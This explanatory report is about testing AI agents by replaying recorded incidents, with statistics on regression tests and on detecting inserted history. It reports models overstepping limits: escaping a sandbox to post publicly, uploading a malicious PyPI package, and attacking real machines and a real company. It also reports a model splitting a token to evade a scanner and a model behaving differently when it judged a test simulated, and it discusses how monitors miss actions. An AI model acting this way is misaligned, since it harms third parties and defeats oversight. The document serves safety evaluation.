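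Most replays don't ask the model who wrote the history, but the instructions in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tell the model there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the beginning of its response. This warning helps test what a model can detect, but shows little about what the model would notice unprompted. In another of Wang and colleagues' tests, 14 models continued conversations in which some of the assistant's turns had been replaced. The models almost never mentioned the replacements, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

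A foreign history can affect a model that doesn't recognise it as foreign. On questions about ethics and power-seeking, Claude Opus 4.5 rejected the inserted reasoning in 87% of cases, compared with 49% for harmless preferences. Yet its ability to identify inserted reasoning fell almost to chance. In some cases it treated the text as its own mistake and corrected it. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model that abandons the recorded plan has noticed the change of author.

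Imitating the new model's style makes inserted text harder to detect. When Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5's own answers as examples for writing the inserted reasoning, detection fell from 34% to 6%. An evaluator could rewrite the commentary in a recorded run this way, but would have to leave the tool calls unchanged, since the recorded tool responses depend on them.

### What if the model suspects a test or knows about the change?

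A model can recognise another model's writing without suspecting a test, for example when a user has switched models partway through a conversation. Williams and colleagues tested for suspicion directly by asking GPT-5.2 whether conversations were real use or evaluations. It classified 5.12% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

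But GPT-5.2 had written both the earlier assistant turns and the new ones. The result therefore shows that regenerating a turn adds few signs of a test when the model stays the same, but not how a different model would react to the earlier turns. To test a change of model, OpenAI could have GPT-5.4 classify its continuations of GPT-5.2's conversations and of its own.

A model may also behave differently because its prompt describes what has changed. When Zhao and colleagues announced their safety gate in the agent's prompt, the gate stopped more runs than replay had predicted. The same replay matched the live results when the gate was unannounced, so the error came from the changed prompt rather than the replay method. The announcement had no visible effect on harm, but with only 10 harmful runs in each group, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

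A new model's prompt may say that the model is on trial or that people will review its deletions. The evaluator can put that prompt at the start of the recorded conversation, but the logged model chose its actions under the old prompt. If the new prompt requires confirmation before every deletion and the recorded run contains three unconfirmed deletions, the new model inherits a history that already breaks its rules.

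## Does avoiding a recorded incident show that the new model is safer?

Developers often keep a run that ended in harm and use it to test later models. They start the new model just before the harmful act and check whether it does the same thing. This is a regression test, which programmers rerun after each change to check that an old fault hasn't returned. Suppose the logged storage agent once deleted all seven snapshots with `delete orders-*`. The developer saves the prefix that ends just before that command, and a later model passes if it writes something safer.

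### Why developers reuse incidents

A recorded incident shows that a situation can arise and that at least one model acted badly in it, so evaluators don't have to guess what to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures the company's existing tests hadn't covered. In one case, OpenAI told a model built for long tasks to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly on GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions asked. Earlier models had given up on that step.

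After several such incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built tests from the failures. It says better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. This is the best argument for the practice, but OpenAI gives no figures, and it also added a monitor before restoring access.

Incident tests can also take very little compute. Chawla and Koul propose that a team record an incident once, store it with the agent's code, and run the test after every code change without calling a model. Vispute and Kadam similarly propose using mock replay to rerun a fixed set of real investigations at each model upgrade.

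A new model that avoids a recorded incident in one replay may only have been lucky, because a language model samples its actions. Ordinary software normally gives the same output for the same input, so if a fault occurred before a change and doesn't occur after it, the change fixed it, at least for that input.

### Choosing a prefix because the model failed there

Suppose 1,000 runs reach the same kind of dangerous moment and the logged model causes harm in 2% of them. The developer saves those 20 runs as tests. If every run carried the same 2% risk, the logged model would avoid the harm in 98% of the tests, on average, on a second try. A new model with the same risk would do equally well, and the developer might think the problem was almost solved.

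Real failures repeat more often than that. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems that do web tasks, then reran each system unchanged, with the model at temperature 0.

| How they repeated the run | Same failure, per try | Same failure in all three tries |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the task from the beginning | 68% | 41% |
| Hold the recorded history fixed up to a chosen point | 81% | 52% |

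Even with the history fixed, the unchanged system avoided its recorded failure in about one try out of five. But restarting the task produced a correct result within three attempts for at most 6.9% of the failures, so most restarts that avoided the recorded failure must have failed in some other way. These results are for failed tasks, and harmful acts may repeat more or less often than those failures did.

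### Sixty continuations each

The evaluator needs control branches from the same prefix to tell whether the new model has improved. Suppose the evaluator restores the storage system to just before the wildcard and runs 60 continuations with each model, and the new model never repeats the deletion. Its deletion rate at this prefix is then below about 5%, with 95% confidence.

Whether avoiding the recorded incident is an improvement depends on the logged model's results. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models had the same rate.

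| Logged model repeats the act | New model repeats the act | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 1.00 |
| 3 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0.24 |
| 5 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0.06 |
| 6 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0.03 |
| 12 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0.0003 |

Six repeats give reasonable evidence that the new model is less likely to delete everything at this prefix, but one repeat gives none. The original incident doesn't count as a repeat, because the evaluator chose the run for containing it.

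A developer who runs each incident test only once per release learns much less, because a model that repeats the act 10% of the time would pass nine times out of ten.

### A safer model at one prefix

Suppose the evaluator does find that the old model repeats the incident six times and the new model never does. Like any test that branches from a chosen moment, this one measures the rate only in that situation. If the situation arises in one run in 1,000, reducing the rate from 10% to zero prevents harm in one run in 10,000. If other kinds of harm rise from 0.5% to 0.6% of runs, the new model causes harm in one more run in 1,000, which is ten times as much as the fix prevents.

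A harmful act in a replay is much stronger evidence about the new model's safety than the absence of one. If the model deletes all the snapshots in a faithfully restored system, the evaluator knows that it can do so, at least after inheriting that history. One case shows this but isn't enough to estimate a rate. If the model deletes nothing, it may still delete the snapshots when it starts from a different point, uses a different method or continues past the end of the replay.

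### Newer models in Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic has replayed three real incidents with later models. In each, a model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a target machine to find a secret. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. An internal research model attacked machines near its target on the network, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target.

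The researchers went back to a point just before the harmful actions in each incident and sampled single turns from nine models, including the one that caused it. The table gives the approximate share of samples in which each model did not go ahead.

| Model sampled | Mythos 5 incident | Research model incident | Opus 4.7 incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that caused the incident | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
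| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | Just under 50% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

When replayed, the original models usually went ahead again, so luck in the original runs is unlikely to explain the newer models' better results. But how safe a model looks depends heavily on which incident is replayed. Opus 5 looks completely reliable if judged by the Mythos 5 incident alone. In the research model's incident, Opus 5 went ahead almost every time, while the much older Opus 4.6 held back in about 85% of samples.

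Anthropic also ran the models from the beginning of simulated capture-the-flag tasks that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of 150 runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 was clearly less harmful than Mythos 5, as the first replay suggested, but its perfect score in that replay did not show that it would still take severely harmful actions in nearly a third of these runs.

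The two tests measured slightly different things. In the simulated runs, more kinds of behaviour counted as harm, such as faking an identity, and an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. Opus 5 caused severe harm only when it wrote, correctly, that its environment was simulated. The 31% therefore does not estimate how often the model would cause harm in real use.

Anthropic warns that the replays may not reliably show how newer models would behave, because each model started from another model's actions and had only one turn. It says a proper assessment would start the model from scratch in a similar environment.

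### Other methods and later steps

A model can avoid the recorded act and still pursue the same goal. In one experiment, Anthropic added a line to a tool's output stating that the host was on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never uploaded its package by the original route, but in 22% of continuations it searched for a simulated place to upload it. When the researchers gave the internal research model unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, it always left them alone and then searched for other targets that might be simulated. Anthropic thinks this search could lead the model to mistake another real system for a simulated one.

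A test can also define the harmful act too narrowly. In another incident OpenAI describes, a scanner blocked a model's command because it contained an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. A regression test that searched for the complete token would have passed this second attempt. In the storage example, a test for the wildcard would miss a model that deletes all seven snapshots by name, or one that sets the retention period to zero days and lets the system delete them overnight. Checking which snapshots remain would catch the first method, but the second only if the replay lasted until the next morning.

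A replay may end before an incident would have happened. The model that posted to GitHub took an hour to get out of its sandbox, so a ten-minute replay could have shown failed attempts and no public post.

Good behaviour in a recording can be just as hard to interpret. The internal research model eventually recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic resampled it from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in 5.5% of continuations. If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop, and Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

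Where a replay starts can also change the result. When the researchers inserted a reminder of the task's scope immediately before Mythos 5's next turn, the model stopped in 90% of continuations. With three turns between the reminder and the test, it stopped in only 40%. An evaluator who always starts replays just after a warning could therefore overestimate how careful a model is.

### OpenAI's Challenging Prompts

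For chat, there is some direct evidence of how well past failures predict a model's behaviour in use. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation, which starts from a representative sample of conversations, with Challenging Prompts, which are difficult prompts from real conversations in which a model had previously misbehaved. OpenAI uses Challenging Prompts for system cards and launch decisions. The comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content and three model releases.

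In 13 of the 27 cases, the rate of misbehaviour in actual use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The representative sample correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those 13 cases, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Across all 27 cases, the representative sample was correct in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

The gap between 12 and 7 is suggestive, but the numbers are small. The representative sample was right in five cases where the Challenging Prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. Even if the cases were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and they aren't fully independent because the same kinds of content recur in each release. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concern extremism, where every model scored 0%, so the prompts predicted no change. Without those three cases, the representative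 sample was right in 9 of 10 and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10.

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of extremist content in use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 turns, although the earlier figure probably comes from only a case or two. For non-violent wrongdoing, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 7.7% to 0% on the Challenging Prompts, but only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 turns in use.

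These results all concern disallowed content in chat. Williams and colleagues did not compare incident prefixes with a representative sample of agent runs, where the result could be different.

### Confirming a fix and testing for rare harm

An incident test is much more convincing when it checks whether a specific change works in the recorded situation. If the company adds a lock that should refuse the wildcard, it can replay the recorded command and see whether the lock refuses it. The test won't show whether the lock handles other commands correctly. Chawla and Koul studied 192 altered versions of corrected tools and found 110 alterations that no test built from the recordings could have detected. These alterations either affected only code that the recorded input never reached or left the tool's decision on that input unchanged.

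The same approach can test a change to an agent's instructions. From the unmodified prefix, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of Anthropic's continuations. With a banner saying that access was not permitted, it did so in 23%, and in nearly all of those it only read data. A firmer note in the user's message reduced the rate to zero. The model and the starting point stayed the same, so the drop is good evidence that the added text reduces this behaviour at that point in the run.

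OpenAI used incident replays to test its new monitor. The monitor caught considerably more misaligned actions than the earlier safeguards, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed as low severity. One was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which timed out before it ran. OpenAI notes that a replay may not reproduce the original misaligned action. When that happens, the monitor has nothing to catch, so a clean result is not evidence that the monitor works.

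A test is less informative if the developer trained the new model on the same incident. The model may have learned to avoid that one case without becoming more careful in general. Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 transcript, which helps other researchers, but the transcript could end up in the training data of later models. Keeping some similar incidents out of training would give a fairer test.

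Incident tests are most valuable for severe failures that are too rare to appear in a representative sample. OpenAI says tests aimed at particular risks remain necessary for this reason. By running 60 continuations from one recorded incident, a developer can repeatedly test the new model in a rare situation. If the model deletes the backups even once, the developer has found a serious problem before release.
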